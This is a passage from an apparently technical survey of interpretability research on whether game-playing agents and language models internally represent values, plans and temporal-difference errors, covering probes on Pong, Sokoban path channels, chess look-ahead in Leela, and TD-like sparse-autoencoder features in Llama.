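The first bracket is the symmetry relation. The part multiplied by α, which they call the informative term, prevents the probe from outputting 0 everywhere. They also trained supervised probes on each layer, using the critic's output as the label.

The unsupervised probe found a direction resembling value in the critic's late layers, but only with some versions of the informative term. In early layers and in the actor, it found which side the ball was on and which side the ball was approaching. Changing α made little difference. The supervised probes did find value in the actor.

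The loss function may explain much of this failure. The critic rated most positions as even until the ball had passed a paddle. In an even position, a probe that matches the critic outputs 0 for both players, which gives a loss of 2α. A probe that outputs +1 when the ball is on the player's own side and −1 when it is on the other has a loss of 0, because its outputs for the two views are always opposite. During most of a rally, the loss is therefore lower for a probe that tracks the ball's side than for one that matches the critic. The researchers suggested that the model might not be learning a true value function. However, a probe trained with this loss could miss value even if the actor represented it clearly.

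The supervised result is also hard to interpret. If the labels barely change until a player misses, a probe can match them by detecting that the ball has gone past the paddle. Dumas and colleagues judged their probes from visualisations and did not score them against the true discounted returns or the critic's output. A commenter suggested moving the paddle so that it misses by increasing amounts, to check whether the probe's output changes as expected reward should, and the team agreed that this would be useful. They also hadn't properly tested normalisation, the step in which CCS subtracts averages. Subtracting a separate average for each side of the court might remove the ball's position from the signal, but it would also remove any part of the value that depends on that position.

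### A Bellman loss for single-player games

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that CCS still requires a dataset with clear positive and negative cases. A single-player game has no opponent whose view could supply the other half of a pair. When a commenter asked about such games, the Pong team posted notes by Klassert that replace the two-player symmetry with relations between successive states.

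The procedure starts with a near-optimal agent and m noisier versions of it, which play many episodes. For each of the m + 1 policies, a linear probe followed by a tanh function reads a value between −1 and 1 from the activations. The loss combines some of the following terms:

- **TD term:** the average of (V(s) − r − γV(s′))², with the next value set to zero at the end of an episode
- **Return term:** the average squared difference between V(s) and the return that followed
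- **Variance term:** minus the variance of V across states, to exclude constant solutions
- **Dominance term:** the sum of (V(s) − Vᵢ(s) − uᵢ(s)²)² over states and noisy policies, where Vᵢ is the value read for noisy policy i and uᵢ is a learned quantity

The dominance term is based on the idea that the original policy should do at least as well as its noisy versions from every state. Because uᵢ² can't be negative, the term can reach zero only if V is at least as large as Vᵢ. The notes propose testing the finished probe on new episodes by comparing its readings with the actual returns. If the game has few actions, one could also plan with the extracted values and check whether the resulting behaviour matches the agent's.

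The TD term penalises correct values when transitions are random, as described in the section on measurement. The variance term has the same flaw as the informative term in Pong, since it rewards a probe for pushing the values of even positions towards the extremes. The dominance term is the only one that uses information about the policies without using rewards, but on its own it doesn't rule out any V, because any V satisfies it if every Vᵢ equals V and every uᵢ is zero. Identifying value therefore depends mostly on the TD and return terms, which both use the true reward.

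The commenter objected that using the true reward feels like cheating, because the point was to discover what the agent values. One could instead look at how a feature affects behaviour, but then it is hard to separate what happens from what the agent expected to happen. The commenter concluded that it may be impossible to model what a system wants without also modelling what it believes.

Wentworth's end-reward check is a compromise that works without knowledge of the goal. In Pong, no point is scored during a rally, so value shouldn't change predictably from one moment to the next. But the ball's side changes predictably, switching between +1 and −1 each time the ball crosses the middle. The ball's direction also reverses predictably when a paddle is about to hit it. A Bellman term without reward labels would therefore penalize both features that misled the probe.

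The penalty might be small if the test only compares neighbouring frames. If the ball crosses the middle once every 50 frames, the squared residual is 4 on one frame and 0 on the other 49, an average of 0.08. Comparing frames further apart would make the penalty much larger. The term would still be low for any consistent forecast of how the rally ends. One example is a forecast of whose paddle will be higher when the rally ends, which also has opposite signs for the two players.

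### Salient features win

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed that the problem seen in Pong also affects the original method. They proved that a probe can achieve a perfect CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could output 1 for x⁺ and 0 for x⁻ when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two outputs always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. They also proved that, with a symmetrical version of the confidence term, swapping any probe's verdict on any chosen set of questions leaves the loss unchanged.

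The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. The researchers therefore ran experiments. In one, they added "Banana" to a random half of a set of prompts about film reviews and "Shed" to the other half. On activations from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, the accuracy of CCS at classifying the reviews fell to about 50%, which is chance. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, classified the added word perfectly instead. In another experiment, each prompt mentioned whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion. They may have done this without tracking an opinion, by detecting whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the final word of the prompt.

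Farquhar and colleagues also compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which data vary most and ignores consistency. The two methods agreed more often than would be expected from their accuracies. This suggests that CCS mostly finds whatever differs most strongly within the pairs.

The proof doesn't apply directly to the Bellman equation. CCS treats each question separately, so reversing one answer doesn't affect the rest. The Bellman equation links each state to its successors, so reversing a single value breaks the equation at neighbouring states. But without known rewards, many signals still satisfy it, and a probe will tend to find the most prominent one.

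Burns argued that only a few features would behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many people and groups. They expect that adding further consistency relations would exclude features like "Banana" but not the beliefs of simulated characters, which can be just as consistent as the model's own. The same difficulty applies to value, because a network may estimate how well things are going for its opponent or for a character in a story, and those estimates can obey the Bellman equation too.

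### Removing distractions

"Banana" can mislead CCS even though the word is the same in both halves of a pair. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that a network may also represent combinations of features. Suppose the value along one direction is +1 for "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. The two texts in each pair then have opposite values, and which one has +1 depends only on the added word. Normalising over the whole dataset doesn't help, because half the "positive" texts have +1 and half have −1, so their average is already zero.

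Their remedy is to sort the pairs into clusters by average activation and normalise each cluster separately. In the "Banana" cluster, every "positive" text has the value +1, so subtracting the average removes that signal. With random words added to the prompts, this raised the accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 53% to 77%, compared with 94% for a supervised probe. With Alice's opinion added, accuracy rose from 56% to 77%. The distractions generally had a weaker effect than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. The remedy didn't make the results less dependent on the wording of the prompt, nor did it separate a model's own knowledge from a character's.

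It is also unlikely to fix the Pong probe. Clustering uses the average of the two halves of a pair, and the ball's side cancels out of that average because it is +1 from one viewpoint and −1 from the other. The method is designed to keep such features, because truth also changes sign between the two halves.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for consistent labels instead of a direction in the activations. Its method, internal coherence maximisation, looks for a set of true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. It reached 77% on a set of maths problems, compared with 67% for CCS, and 91% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, compared with 63% for CCS. Even a perfect set of labels wouldn't show where in the network the information is, so a search for a value signal would still need a probe.

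Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of these methods under harder conditions and found none reliable. When a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a maths problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Changing the tense of the solution, which is presumably less salient to the model, lowered accuracy by less than 2 points for most of them. On a set of political statements, nearly all the methods tracked the speaker's political leaning more closely than factual accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy.

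They also tried combining the CCS loss with correct labels for an easy task, which helped only in some cases. Hänni had suggested a similar approach for games, adding labels for positions one move from a win. In another of their tests, most methods became poor at distinguishing safe computer commands from malicious ones when 99% or all of the training examples were safe. Recordings of an expert player may be similarly one-sided, because the expert rarely gets into losing positions.

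### Listing every candidate

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) explains why CCS favours salient features. On Amazon reviews, probes trained on Llama-2-7B reached an accuracy of 93% with the full loss, 94% with the confidence term alone, and 67% with the consistency term alone. Preventing the trivial solution in other ways didn't restore the accuracy, so the confidence term must do more than prevent it. It also pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. A direction with little variation nearly satisfies the consistency term whatever it represents, because the two halves of a pair almost cancel along it.

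They argue that the sum of the two halves should be small relative to the variation of the halves themselves. In one version of their method, this amounts to finding the direction v that makes the following sum as negative as possible:

Σ (v·x⁺)(v·x⁻)

Here x⁺ and x⁻ are the normalised activations for each pair, and v has length 1. The sum is most negative when the two readings are large and have opposite signs. Minimising it is an eigenvalue problem with an exact solution, so the result doesn't depend on random starting weights. The method's accuracy was close to that of CCS wherever CCS was reliable.

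The solution also includes a list of directions, each with a number for how strongly it satisfies the relation. If only one number stands out, the pairs probably isolate a single feature. On COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects, two stood out. The first direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second identified the correct answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS probes.

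Pong pairs have the same structure, so this method could list the ball's side, its direction of travel and a value signal as separate candidates, provided the network represents them in sufficiently different directions. A researcher could then compute each candidate's Bellman residual during rallies and compare the candidates with small residuals against who won each point.

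## Values, plans and look-ahead inside game-playing agents

A search for value signals is easier to interpret when researchers also know what else the network computes. They knew little about this for the Pong actor. They have learned much more about networks that play chess and the puzzle game Sokoban, where they have found the clearest evidence of plans. A plan represents the actions an agent is going to take, while a value is a number for how much reward to expect, and a network can have either without the other.

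### Agents with a value output

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, has a network with one output for moves and another for value. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts in this network by training linear probes to predict quantities such as king safety, taken from the handwritten evaluation rules of Stockfish, another chess program. They also fitted a weighted sum of such quantities to the value output at many points in training. Early on, the pieces on the board accounted for most of the value, and their weights settled close to the ones chess players use. Mobility and king safety began to matter later. A close fit shows which quantities the value depends on, but the network may combine them in another way.

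In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Jacob Hilton and colleagues studied an agent that plays CoinRun, a game in which a character has to get past saws and enemies to reach a coin. They used attribution, which divides an output among the features in an earlier layer, and found that coins raised the agent's value output and obstacles lowered it. When they edited the weights so that the network no longer detected a type of obstacle, the agent failed more often at that obstacle. Because the value and move outputs shared most of their layers, the edit changed both, so the failures don't show that the agent was using its value estimate.

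*Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn* (2023) divides a value output more finely, using a Go network that estimates white's chance of winning. The method removes stones from the board and measures how the output changes. From these changes it calculates a "Harsanyi interaction" for each group of stones, which is the part of the group's effect that appears only when all its stones are present. For example, if two stones raise the output by 0.05 and 0.02 when each stands alone, and by 0.15 together, their interaction is 0.15 − 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.08. According to the paper's main theorem, a small number of these interactions explains the output, even when some stones are removed.

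Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that follows AlphaZero's design. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse layers to imitate the layers of its network, an approach related to sparse autoencoders. In the last layer they found a "high value" feature, which should be active on every square when the value output, on a scale from −1 to 1, is above 0.8. The output was above 0.8 in 89.9% of cases when the feature was active, but the feature was active in only 41.6% of cases when the output was that high. For a "low value" feature and outputs below −0.8, the figures were 83.1% and 77.7%.

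The network has to compute its value output from its last layer, so we should expect something there to track value. The two features also detect positions that are nearly decided, but they can't rank a position worth 0.3 against one worth 0.1, and choosing most moves requires that kind of comparison.

### Probing for a plan in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network that plays Sokoban well. The most studied version has three layers with memory, and each runs three times per move. Every layer keeps 32 numbers for each square of the grid and updates them from the numbers at neighbouring squares. The network has no built-in model of the game, but it solves more levels if it gets extra time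 before its first move.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether such an agent plans. They used probes rather than attribution because interpreting attribution maps can depend on subjective judgement. For each square, one probe was trained to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict "never". The correct predictions depend on what the agent does later in the episode.

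Each probe was linear, with only 160 weights, and took as input the 32 numbers for a single square. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the raw board. Since the answer for most squares is "never", they scored the probes by macro F1, which gives rare answers as much weight as common ones. In all three layers, the probes on the agent's activations scored far higher than those on the raw board. Using a 3×3 patch instead of one square helped the raw-board probes considerably but hardly helped the activation probes, so the network had already brought the relevant information about other squares to each square. But a raw-board probe limited to nine squares has no information about where a distant target is, so the activation probes' higher scores show that the network has processed the board, not that it uses the result.

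The decoded plans also improved with time. When the researchers forced the agent to stand still for five steps, giving it 15 extra rounds of computation, the probes predicted its later moves better. In individual levels, the planned routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, and some changed direction after reaching an obstacle.

To test whether the agent follows the decoded plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the direction for its first step. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random directions of similar size.

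| Route changed | Direction added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's | from probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's | random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | from probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random directions worked surprisingly often, though their success varied widely between random probes, so disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to send the agent the long way round. The probe's directions still did much better in every case except the box's route in the first layer, where the gap was modest. The agent therefore acts on the plan in its activations, even when that plan is worse than the one it would otherwise have made. This did not require anyone to find or change a value signal, although adding "never" to a route might also lower something like a value for that route.

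### How the network extends a plan and drops a bad one

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how another network of the same design builds its plan. They could read the plan directly from the network's channels, without probes. The network's three layers have 96 channels, each a map of the board with one number per square, and 59 of them, called "path channels", represent the plan. In a "box down" channel, for example, a high number at a square means the agent will push a box down from there. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others the more distant future, which allows the network to plan two pushes across the same square at different times.

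When the researchers erased the path channels' state from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. Changing the box channels directly altered the agent's next action 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% when using a probe's direction. For the agent's own movement, the rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute these gaps to the earlier probes also putting weight on channels that only correlate with the plan.

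The network begins a plan by detecting boxes and targets and activating the first squares of a path next to them. Plan-extension kernels then lengthen the path one square at a time, some forward from a box and others backward from a target. A kernel is a small grid of weights that computes each square's new number from the numbers around it. Kernels that continue straight ahead are stronger than kernels that turn, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue straight. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative numbers, which stop the path.

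The same kernels let the network abandon a path. In one large level, a path growing backward from a target reaches a fork, continues straight on and later hits a wall. The negative number at the wall spreads back along the path and weakens it until the network switches to the other branch. When the researchers made the numbers at the wall positive, the network kept the blocked path and planned to push the box through the wall.

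They then searched 512 levels for places where a planned square lost more than half its strength in one step after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the distant-future channels and 48.9% in the near-future ones. The near-future figure may be lower partly because negative numbers have another use in those channels, where different directions suppress each other at the same square. If two routes are equally good, this suppression makes the network settle on one. When the researchers cut the connections between two competing channels, both routes stayed active.

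Four other networks that they trained separately had developed similar channels and kernels.

### Whether the path channels hold values

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path channels work somewhat like a Q function. The number for a direction at a square rises if that direction leads towards a target and falls if it leads into a wall. These changes resemble the way values spread backward from a reward. The network follows the direction with the highest number.

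However, the numbers don't follow the reward that trained the network. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward, putting a box on a target adds 1, and finishing the level adds 10. Leaving out discounting and any steps the agent takes without pushing, getting the last box home in 7 pushes is worth 11 − 0.7 = 10.3, and doing it in 13 pushes is worth 9.7. A correct Q function would give the shorter route a higher value. When the researchers started the network with both routes partly planned, each two squares short of completion, it chose the longer one. When the long route lacked three squares and the short one lacked two, it chose the short one. The network usually takes short routes because it finishes planning them sooner, and its activations don't record that short routes earn more reward.

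The path channels could still produce a false positive in a test that only measures correlation with value. On boards much larger than those used in training, the activations fade as a path gets longer, just as a discounted value shrinks with distance from the reward. Multiplying the kernels that maintain the plan by 1.2 reduced the fading, and the network could then solve a 40×40 level it had failed before. But in the experiment with two routes, the longer route won because its activation arrived stronger, the opposite of what discounting would produce.

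This network also has a trained critic, and Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that it computes value by counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, the network derives its value from the plan. Anyone who knows the rewards can do the same, as in the calculation for the two routes. A linear probe trained on returns could also learn to count planned squares. It would then predict value well even though the network never compares values when it chooses a route.

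They go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, with a value function of its own. The evidence for the search is strong, since they can trace it through the weights and redirect it, but the evidence for the value function is weaker. The path channels rank routes, but nobody has shown that their numbers match expected reward on any scale, and those numbers leave out a cost that the reward includes.

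### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela normally combines its network with a tree search, but the network also plays well alone. Given only the current position, it computes a probability for every legal move in a single pass through 15 layers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested whether this computation takes later moves into account. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solves and a weaker network doesn't. They count both players' moves, so the third move of a solution is the starting player's second.

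The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board, so the researchers could use activation patching, which means running the network on two inputs and copying some activations from one run into the other. For the second input, they altered the position slightly in a way that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but had little effect on the weaker network's. They copied activations one square at a time and measured the change in the log odds of the correct first move. In layer 10, patching the square where the player's piece would land on the third move lowered those log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the 61 squares with no special role averaged 0.55.

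The network also has an attention head (a component that moves information between squares) that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting that connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe identified the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

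Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play in each puzzle, so their results don't show that the network compares lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examines 609 positions in which Leela gave two good lines about the same probability. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the first move of the other more likely, as expected if the network compares the lines. Cruz also found evidence of look-ahead to the fifth move and weaker evidence for the seventh. The mechanism varies with the position, and the attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters more in lines that end in checkmate. Cruz concludes that these experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

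The network seems to process rival moves largely in parallel. Lin and colleagues took the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves and found that the two sets overlapped by 7% on average, and by less than 2% when the network was confident. In confident positions, ablating a feature changed later features for the same move by 67% on average, but changed those for the rival move by less than 2%.

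Much of the comparison may therefore happen only at the end, when the network turns the scores of all the moves into probabilities. These scores need not be values. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that training fits the move probabilities to the share of visits each move receives in a tree search. Two moves that are equally certain to win can receive very different shares. The scores are preferences, in the sense used in the debate about action-value neurons.

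### Good values, wrong moves

Sandmann and colleagues also found thousands of "forgotten" puzzles, in which the correct move ranks first at some intermediate layer of Leela's network but not in the final output. They applied the network's output stage to the activations of earlier layers, which shows the move the network would have chosen had it stopped there. All three kinds of evidence for look-ahead from Jenner and colleagues reappeared in 8,648 such puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects, so look-ahead still seemed to work.

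Most of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the correct move with a quiet one. The researchers suspected a learned preference for safe play and steered the network away from it. A change to layer 13 that made the network respond less to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

In 97.0% of these puzzles, the value output gave the player a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. But the researchers got those values by running the network on the position after each move. When the network chooses a move, it receives only the current position, and it may never compute the values of the positions that follow. The accuracy of the value output therefore reveals little about how the network picks its moves. The value and move outputs can disagree in this way even though they serve the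 same goal, unlike the actors and critics of the agents in a later section, which have different goals.

The two outputs also describe different players, which matters for any Bellman test. Training fits the value output to the results of games in which the tree search chooses the moves. On forgotten puzzles, the search gives 93.1% of its visits to the correct move. Suppose the correct move leads to a position worth 0.95 to the player and a quiet move leads to one worth 0.6. If the search always finds the correct move, the current position is worth 0.95. If the network plays alone, finding the correct move only 10% of the time and playing the quiet move otherwise, the position is worth 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.635. A value output of 0.95 would then satisfy the Bellman equation for the engine with search but be 0.315 too high for the network alone.

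### Bellman residuals, so far only on outputs

None of these studies reports a Bellman residual for an internal signal. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) comes closest, computing one-step TD errors on 8,192 opening positions for networks that play 9×9 Go. However, it tests the networks' outputs, which were already trained to predict value. It uses the TD errors to estimate how far these predictions are from the unknown true values, but they are an uncertain substitute because residuals can be small while value errors are large.

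Sokoban would be a good game for testing an internal signal because its rewards are known. It is also deterministic, so double sampling is unnecessary if the agent always takes its preferred action. A researcher could sum the path channels over the board, calibrate the sum against returns in some levels, and compute its TD errors in others. If the sum counts the remaining pushes, its TD errors might be small, because each push removes one planned square and incurs one step penalty.

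Levels with a stuck box would show whether the sum is more than a count of active squares. The network can't complete a route for such a box, so fewer squares may be active. If the sum were only a count, it would change as if the agent were closer to finishing the level. The true value is much lower, because the agent can no longer earn the 10 points for finishing.

Leela's separate features for rival moves suggest where to look for Hänni's relation, in which the value of the current situation equals the highest value among the options. A test would need one number for each candidate move and another for the whole position. The "high value" feature is a poor candidate for the position's value because it mostly signals that a game is nearly won.

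## Prediction-error features when language models learn from rewards in a prompt

A chess network such as Leela learns its value estimates during training, but a language model can improve at a small task within a single prompt while its weights stay fixed. The prompt lists earlier attempts and the points each one earned, and the model's later choices earn more. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. If the model uses values to do this, it has to compute them from the text, perhaps updating them with TD errors.

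In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) looked for these errors in Llama 3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters.

### A game with two choices

In their two-step task, the first choice (left or right) leads to a state called "apple" or one called "orange" and earns no points. The second choice, again left or right, earns points and ends the episode. The same choices always have the same outcome. Llama played 100 runs of 30 episodes each, with random actions in the first seven episodes of every run. It often found the best pair of choices, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance.

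Because the first step is unrewarded, the task can distinguish Q-learning from a learner that counts only immediate reward. Suppose the orange state offers 0 or 5 points and the apple state offers 2 or 8. The learner that counts only immediate reward values both first choices at 0. Q-learning also counts the best later reward, discounted by γ = 0.99, so it values going to the apple state at 7.92 and going to the orange state at 4.95.

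Demircan and colleagues compared several models of Llama's choices by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the choices Llama made. Q-learning scored 2729 and a "myopic" version with γ = 0 scored 2864. The difference was statistically reliable (p = 0.001 across the 100 runs) but small. It comes to 1.35 per run of 46 choices, so Q-learning gave each choice only about 3% more probability on average.

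A third model, in which Llama repeats whatever it has done most often in a state, scored 5745, which is worse than guessing. This makes it a weak comparison, since any model with an adjustable amount of randomness can at least match guessing. A reviewer suggested a better one, a "look-up" model that favours the action taken in the same state during the best episode so far. It also fitted worse than Q-learning.

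### The feature in block 34

Llama has 80 layers, or blocks, and each outputs 8,192 numbers per token. Demircan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on each block's activations just before Llama's choices. They included versions of the task in which the rewards or transitions changed halfway through, because such changes cause large TD errors. They then correlated every feature with the TD errors of the Q-learning model.

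The feature that best matched the prediction error was in block 34, with a correlation of 0.58, so the two share about a third of their variance. The feature also jumped when the rewards or transitions changed.

To test whether Llama relies on this feature, the researchers replaced block 34's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and set the feature to zero. Llama earned significantly fewer points, and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Zeroing the block's feature least correlated with TD error did not make the choices less like Q-learning, so the reconstruction alone didn't cause that change. This is a weak control, though, because the least correlated feature may have little to do with the task. Zeroing a feature that tracks the latest reward would be a stronger control.

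Scaling the TD feature by −10 weakened the correlations of later features with both Q-values and TD errors, as expected if later blocks use the feature to compute values. However, such a large change also pushes activations far outside their normal range, which could disrupt later blocks in other ways.

Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B had features with similar correlations, but they played the two-step task worse than Llama, and Q-learning described their choices less well. A model can therefore contain a feature that resembles a TD error without choosing as a TD learner would.

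### From a correlation to an algorithm

The correlation of 0.58 is the highest among perhaps two thousand candidate features. There were 80 blocks, and each autoencoder had at most a few dozen active features. Random noise is still unlikely to explain the result, because the best of two thousand noise features would reach a correlation of only about 0.05 over 6,000 independent choices. The greater risk is that the selected feature represents something related to TD error rather than TD error itself.

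Reward is one such quantity. If the Q-values start at zero and the rewards never change, the values approach the correct ones from below, so the TD error is never negative. With the learning rate of 0.1 that Demircan and colleagues used, an action that earns 8 points produces errors of 8, 7.2 and 6.5 on its first three occurrences. A feature that responded to the latest reward, but less strongly as the outcome became familiar, would follow these errors closely. The researchers also averaged the TD error over the last four transitions. They chose four partly because it matched the activations well, which gave them some extra freedom to improve the match.

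The feature could also track surprise rather than prediction error. Dopamine neurons distinguish the two by firing less when an expected reward is missing, but here only the versions with a change halfway through can produce a negative error. A sparse-autoencoder feature also can't fall below zero, so representing a negative error would require a resting level above zero, as dopamine neurons have, or a second feature. Looking separately at the steps where the outcome was worse than expected would show whether the feature falls, as expected for prediction error, or rises, as expected for surprise.

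The comparison with myopic errors could also be sharper. Given the same learning rate and past rewards, the two kinds of error are identical on the second step, because no state follows it. They differ only on the first step, where the myopic error is always zero. Computing the correlation on first steps alone would directly test whether value passes from one state to another.

TD errors also shrink over a run as the learner improves, so any feature that changes steadily with the episode number will correlate with their size. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's permutation test for slow drift would work here if different runs used different rewards.

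### Predicting another learner's moves

The second task used a five-by-five grid, where entering the goal square earned +1 and every other step earned −1. Llama read the records of 50 Q-learning agents and predicted each agent's next move.

Llama's predictions improved as it read more, and they were better with the true rewards than with random ones. Removing the rewards also made its later predictions worse. Reversing their signs did less harm, possibly because the goal's reward still differed from every other square's. Llama may therefore use rewards partly as a landmark.

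In this task Demircan and colleagues found features that correlated with the agents' TD errors at 0.75 or more. Setting four of them to zero, each in a different block, made Llama's predictions significantly worse, while zeroing control features in the same blocks had very little effect. But these errors belong to the agents Llama was reading about, so the features could be part of a model of those agents' learning, as with the beliefs of simulated characters.

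The look-up model made predictions much like Llama's on the small grid, so the researchers tried a seven-by-seven grid in which every episode started from a random square. The look-up model dropped to about chance, but Llama still learned to predict the moves. This rules out simple copying from the best episode. Llama could still have managed without TD learning, by using the agent's coordinates, which the prompt gave at each step, to work out where the goal was and predict moves towards it.

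### TD errors without reward

The third task had no rewards. The researchers placed 15 words on a graph with three groups of five. Every word had four neighbours, and only a few links joined the groups. Llama read a random walk of 401 words and predicted the next word at each step. Its accuracy reached 24.3%, close to the maximum of 25% possible when four neighbours are equally likely to come next.

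TD learning applies here because it can predict more than reward. The successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, gives the expected number of present and future visits to each state, with later visits discounted. Write M(s,j) for the expected visits to j starting from s. In the chain from A to B with γ = 0.9, M(A,A) is 1 and M(A,B) is 0.9. Its TD error is

δ(j) = 1[s = j] + γM(s′,j) − M(s,j)

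The first term, which is 1 if the current state is j and 0 otherwise, takes the place of the reward. A learner can therefore have a TD error for every state even when there are no rewards. If there are rewards, multiplying the expected visits to each state by the reward there and adding the results gives the value. In the chain, leaving A earns 0 and leaving B earns 1, so V(A) = 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

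Demircan and colleagues compared Llama's features with the successor representation and with a simpler model that counts how often each word follows another. For every word, they took the feature with the highest correlation. These correlations averaged 0.62 for the successor representation and 0.49 for the simpler model's transition probabilities. The gap was larger for the error signals, with averages of 0.60 for the TD error and 0.18 for surprise, which depends on how improbable the latest transition was under the counts.

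The first gap is weak evidence of TD learning. M(s,j) is highest when s is j, so a feature that only detects the word for j will correlate with it. On a graph of this kind with γ = 0.99, the correlation is about 0.6 once the successor representation is fully learned. The same feature correlates slightly negatively with the transition probabilities, because no word follows itself. The gap between the error signals is stronger evidence, because arriving at a word also produces a high surprise for that word. But surprise is a logarithm, and a few extreme values early in the walk could lower its correlation.

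Zeroing the feature in block 64 that best matched the TD error lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9% and distorted the grouping of words in the next block. Correlations with the successor representation also fell in later blocks. But correlations with the TD error soon recovered, so the model probably carries similar information elsewhere.

Llama clearly represented more than single transitions. From about block 20, a linear classifier could identify the words that link one group to another, even though each run assigned words to the graph at random. How Llama learned this is less clear. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* argues that a model can trace a graph with a simple rule: if B followed A earlier, predict B the next time A appears. Removing the attention heads that implement this rule substantially worsened performance.

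However, copying can't explain everything. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), each position on a hidden grid produced one of four words at random, and the model correctly predicted transitions between words it had never seen together. In *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues mixed walks on two graphs in one prompt for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B and found that its activations represented the two graphs in separate directions. They conclude that copying and inference about structure operate together. Either copying or inference could produce accurate predictions without a TD error.

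### How a transformer can run TD learning

Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, can at least do TD learning with fixed weights. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* for a transformer with linear attention, a simplified form of attention.

The prompt has one column for each observed step. A column contains a list of numbers describing the state, φ(s), the discounted description of the next state, γφ(s′), and the reward r. A final column describes the state whose value the network should estimate. The estimate is w·φ(s), where w starts at zero. With suitable weights, each layer performs one update:

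w ← w + (α/n) Σ δᵢφ(sᵢ)

The sum covers all n steps in the prompt. The slot that held the reward in each column always contains that step's current TD error, r + γw·φ(s′) − w·φ(s), although the network never writes out w itself. In the final column, the same slot contains minus the estimated value.

For the chain from A to B, with one prompt column per step and α/n = 0.5, the two slots start at 0 and 1. They hold 0.45 and 0.5 after one layer, and 0.45 and 0.25 after two. These are the errors from the first three passes in the table on dopamine's backward shift, but here each pass is a layer, and the whole computation happens while the network reads one prompt.

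Training can also produce such weights. Wang and colleagues trained every weight of a three-layer transformer to estimate values in 4,000 randomly generated environments. The trained weights closely matched the construction, apart from their scale, but not when the transitions or the state descriptions were the same in every environment. For a single layer, they proved that once the weights enter a certain set that includes the TD solution, training keeps them there. They didn't prove that training will bring the weights into that set.

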